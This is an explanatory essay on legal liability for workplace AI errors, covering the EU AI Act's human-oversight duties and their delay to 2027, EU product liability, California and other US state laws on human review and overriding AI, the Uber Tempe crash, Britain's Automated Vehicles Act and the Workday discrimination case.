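A liability cap has a similar effect on a supplier. If the supplier owes at most $12,000, it has little financial reason to spend $30,000 on a repair for this clinic, however many errors the repair would prevent. It may still make the repair to keep its customers if they can tell that the software is at fault.

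It is often hard to know in advance who can prevent an error most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested that the loss should then fall on the party best placed to pay someone else to prevent the error. For most AI tools at work, that party is the employer. It has contracts with both the supplier and the worker, so it can bargain for a repair, pay for review time, or choose different software.

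The main objection is that a worker who will never have to pay might stop checking, which in the visible case would cost the clinic $52,000. The clinic can prevent most of this by setting aside time for review, testing a sample of the notes, and asking the worker to explain how she checked them. If she skips a review that she had the time and information to do, the clinic can discipline her, whether or not an error got through.

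## Laws on human oversight and who must make it possible

Some laws on human oversight of AI only require an organisation to involve a person. Others require the supplier or the employer to give that person the means to do the review, and a few would protect a worker who overrules the AI.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and employers

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules, but its oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The wholesaler's price-quoting system would not normally count as high-risk.

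Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank 400 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-ranked applications and decides whom to interview.

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text as of July 2026, lists what the system must enable the recruiter to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. She must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its rankings correctly and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse a ranking and stop the system safely. For example, she needs a way to find out if the system tends to mark people down for career breaks.

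The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the regulator.

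Together these duties cover most of what Crootof, Kaminski and Price think a person needs before anyone can fairly hold them responsible.

| What the recruiter needs | Supplier's duty | Employer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Build in ways to override and stop the system | Give her the authority to use them |
| Information | Let her understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
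| Judgement | Let her stay aware of automation bias | Choose a competent person and train her |
| Time | None stated | "Necessary support", which could include time |

The Act's oversight requirements are weakest on time. To find a good applicant whom the system ranked too low, the recruiter may have to read the other 380 applications, which takes 19 hours at three minutes each. An employer could give her full authority to look at any application but no time to do so. The requirement of "necessary support" should rule this out, but the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough.

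Article 26 also does not give the recruiter a right to see the logs that the employer must keep. If a rejected applicant complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted the records showing what the recruiter saw.

The duties will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can warn a recruiter about the bias, but it can't change an employer's target of filling every vacancy in a week. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when a person understands a system well enough.

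Employers may therefore rely on paperwork alone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show that the recruiter is in charge of the system, but not that she has ever overruled it. Neither article expressly requires the employer to test how many of the system's errors she catches.

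### No duty on the person overseeing

Under Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the supplier must enable the recruiter to oversee the system, and the employer must equip her to do it. The articles place no duty on her. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Act does not fine the recruiter for missing a bad ranking.

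This depends on her being an employee. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority". An employed recruiter uses the system under the company's authority, but a freelance recruiter who buys ranking software for her own business would be the deployer, with all of a deployer's duties.

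An employer can still discipline its recruiter. Article 26 lets the employer organise its own resources when it carries out the supplier's oversight measures. This would allow a staff policy requiring the recruiter to review every ranking.

The employer can't use a contract to transfer the duty it owes the regulator, so it is liable for any fine for failing to train her. But neither article forbids a clause in which she promises to repay the fine or the compensation a rejected applicant wins. The Act expressly lets EU countries give workers more protection, and national employment law decides whether such a clause is valid. It would be invalid in Germany but might be valid in a country with weaker rules.

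Article 26 could still help her defend herself against a claim. If the employer accused her of carelessness, she could answer that it had never trained her or given her the authority to reject a ranking, and that the law required it to do both. The argument would be strongest where courts already reduce a claim because the employer was partly at fault. It would be weak if she had the training, the authority and enough time to review the list, but approved it without opening it.

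### The postponement to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring. According to its *Timeline*, the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June to a new regulation that moves that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

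The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay in its recitals. The technical standards for suppliers were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess compliance, which made the rules more of a burden than lawmakers had expected. The delay is easier to defend for suppliers, who need to know what to build, than for employers, who do not need a European technical standard to train a recruiter or give her time.

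The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems, including the wholesaler's. The Act had required suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", but it now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. Lawmakers argued that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. This was the Act's main training duty for the sales clerk, and an employer can now meet it more easily while leaving her unprepared for her tool's errors.

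### What injured people can claim from suppliers

The AI Act regulates companies but does not create a right to compensation for people harmed by an AI error. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's failure to meet its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.

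Without that directive, anyone suing an employer for poor oversight has to rely on national law. For claims against suppliers, the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale or into use after that date.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is the main exception. As under Britain's Consumer Protection Act, an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If the supplier defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the defect. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

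Suppose an AI scribe sold in Ireland in 2027 leaves out a patient's remark that she has stopped taking ramipril. Her doctor signs the note, a hospital gives her the drug again, and she has a dangerous reaction. She could claim compensation from the supplier. A liability cap in the hospital's contract would not limit her claim, because the directive forbids suppliers to exclude or restrict their liability to injured people by contract.

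The supplier would probably point out that the doctor should have caught the omission. Under the directive, the doctor's failure to do so does not reduce what the supplier owes the patient if a defect also caused her injury, though national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from the hospital or the doctor. The supplier could still argue that its instruction to check every draft means the scribe was not defective. The directive, like the British Act, takes a product's instructions into account.

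Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for business, and lost or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes. The wholesaler therefore could not recover its loss on the mispriced quote, and the client whose shelves collapsed could not recover the €50,000 for its stock. A warehouse worker injured by the falling shelves could claim if the AI system was defective, even if a colleague had carelessly passed on the wrong load limit.

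### American laws that only require a reviewer

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but many states have passed narrower rules. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, distinguishes laws that only require human review from laws that put the worker "in command" by letting them reject or change the output.

Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice forbids AI from making critical decisions without "human involvement". A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. As Khan describes them, neither law addresses whether the reviewer has time to disagree or what happens to a reviewer who does. The Utah and California laws on police reports also require an officer's review, though California's at least preserves the AI's first draft.

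A simple review can release the organisation from another duty. California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A nurse who clicks through 50 waiting messages at the end of a shift spares the clinic from adding 50 disclaimers. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become "an escape clause" in practice.

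On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stronger law, SB 947. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. A manager therefore cannot approve the system's score without other evidence.

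SB 947 protects the worker the system judges, but not the manager who checks its judgement. It could help the senior engineer if software scored her on how many faulty changes she had approved, because her employer could not dismiss her on that score alone. It would not stop a manager who read about one failed change from personally deciding to dismiss her.

### Protection for a worker who overrides the AI

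Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they campaigned for in California. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected healthcare workers. One of them, AB 2575, came closest to addressing blame for AI errors.

GovBuddy's legislation-tracking page *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. The bill would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI recommendation about timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. Because the protection covered both choices, a nurse would not have been safer simply by agreeing with the AI. A hospital could still have required her to follow its written policies, but not a policy of always accepting the AI's advice.

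The word "solely" still let employers dismiss a worker who overrode an AI system if they had another reason. If a nurse had overridden an AI system's low-risk rating of a patient and ordered tests that turned out to be unnecessary, the hospital could not have dismissed her just for that. But it could have argued that she had also failed to meet the professional standard of care, and the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide whether that was the real reason.

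In lawsuits by patients, the bill would also have stopped a supplier or hospital from arguing that a worker's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's fault and the harm. That defence could leave the supplier owing nothing. Under the bill, the supplier could still have asked a jury to assign part of the fault, say 40%, to the worker.

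The final text of AB 2575 gave healthcare workers no immunity from liability when an AI system causes harm. Khan had described the bill as protecting them, but was writing before the final amendments. The final text left malpractice claims and licensing proceedings in place, and it exempted malpractice suits against licensed staff from its rule on defences.

National Nurses United (2026), whose California affiliate co-sponsored AB 2575, argued that the bill would stop developers and hospitals from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from the bill's opponents, replied that providers use AI only to assist with care decisions, not to make them. That is a better argument against restricting the tools than against protecting staff, because if the AI only assists, a hospital has little reason to punish a nurse merely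 for rejecting the AI's advice.

After the veto, a supplier in California can still try to blame the nurse who trusted its AI. It cannot blame the AI itself, because state law already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Blaming the nurse may often fail, because courts usually require a superseding cause to be hard to foresee, and suppliers can easily foresee that a busy nurse will accept a recommendation.

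Newsom did sign AB 1979, another bill on clinical AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises the bill's July version, which required clinics to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed professionals could still exercise independent judgement. Like Article 26, this puts a duty on the employer. GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) describes another new law, which requires developers to document the limits and testing of clinical AI that carries a foreseeable risk of bias. The clinic receives this information, but the law does not require it to tell the nurse.

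| Law or bill | Main rule | Status | Protection for the person using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 1642 | Human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions | Law since 2025 | None in the rule itself |
| California SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal by AI alone | Signed September 2026 | None for the reviewing manager |
| California AB 1979 | Clinics take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgement | Signed September 2026 | Indirect, through the clinic's duty |
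| California AB 2575 | No retaliation solely for overriding or relying on clinical AI | Vetoed September 2026 | Direct |

Khan also describes a bill that goes beyond healthcare, California's SB 1011, which would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that could pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. That ban would have addressed time pressure, which a right to override does not relieve.

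### The test driver in Tempe

The law on road vehicles can treat people who supervise a machine in very different ways. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

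The investigators concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. The investigators also blamed Uber for having weak safety procedures, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with their complacency about the automation.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

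The Uber test driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and one main task. She could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching. But Uber knew it was asking someone to stay alert for hours while the car usually needed no help, and it removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. Prosecuting her did nothing to correct those decisions. Uber suspended its tests after the crash and later added safeguards, including a second person in the car.

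### Immunity in the driving seat

Britain has a different rule for cars that a regulator has approved as self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" when the system takes over and commits no offence through how the car then drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company responsible for the system, which can be fined or lose its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it must disclose.

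The immunity has limits. The car can ask the person to take over, but must give them enough time. Once that time ends, they are responsible for the driving, even if they ignored the request. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. Someone injured by a car driving itself can generally claim from its insurer under a separate 2018 Act, without proving that anybody drove carelessly.

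Vasquez would not have qualified, because she was supervising an unapproved test vehicle. British law counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that still needs a person to watch the road therefore can't be approved as self-driving, and that person remains the driver. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

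A similar rule for office AI would require suppliers either to promise that an output needs no checking and answer for its errors, or to admit that it needs checking and leave the employer to make that possible. Suppliers could no longer advertise hours of saved labour while using the human reviewer as an excuse for every mistake.

The comparison with cars is limited. A regulator can test whether a car stays in its lane and stops for pedestrians, but no regulator could approve a general-purpose language model for every task it might perform, from drafting safety notices to quoting prices. Approval might work for a narrow system, such as one that reads a single type of scan.

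### When the supplier acts as the employer's agent

American discrimination law offers another way to sue a supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

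Workday argued that it only sold software and made no hiring decisions. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its software. Mobley alleged that these employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin distinguished this from software that mechanically applies the employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

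Both were early rulings, and neither decided whether Workday had discriminated. They matter because the agent here is the supplier, not its software. A clause saying that a supplier is not its customer's agent, like those in the business terms of OpenAI and xAI, would not necessarily defeat such a claim, because an applicant has not signed that contract and a court can look at what the supplier actually does.

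This reasoning rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it does not carry over easily to other AI errors. A patient harmed by an AI scribe's omission, for example, could not use it. It also doesn't remove the employer's own liability, but these federal laws generally don't make individual staff personally liable. If a company's AI system unlawfully screened out older applicants, they could bring claims against the company and perhaps its supplier, but the recruiter who saw only the top 20 names would owe them nothing under those laws.
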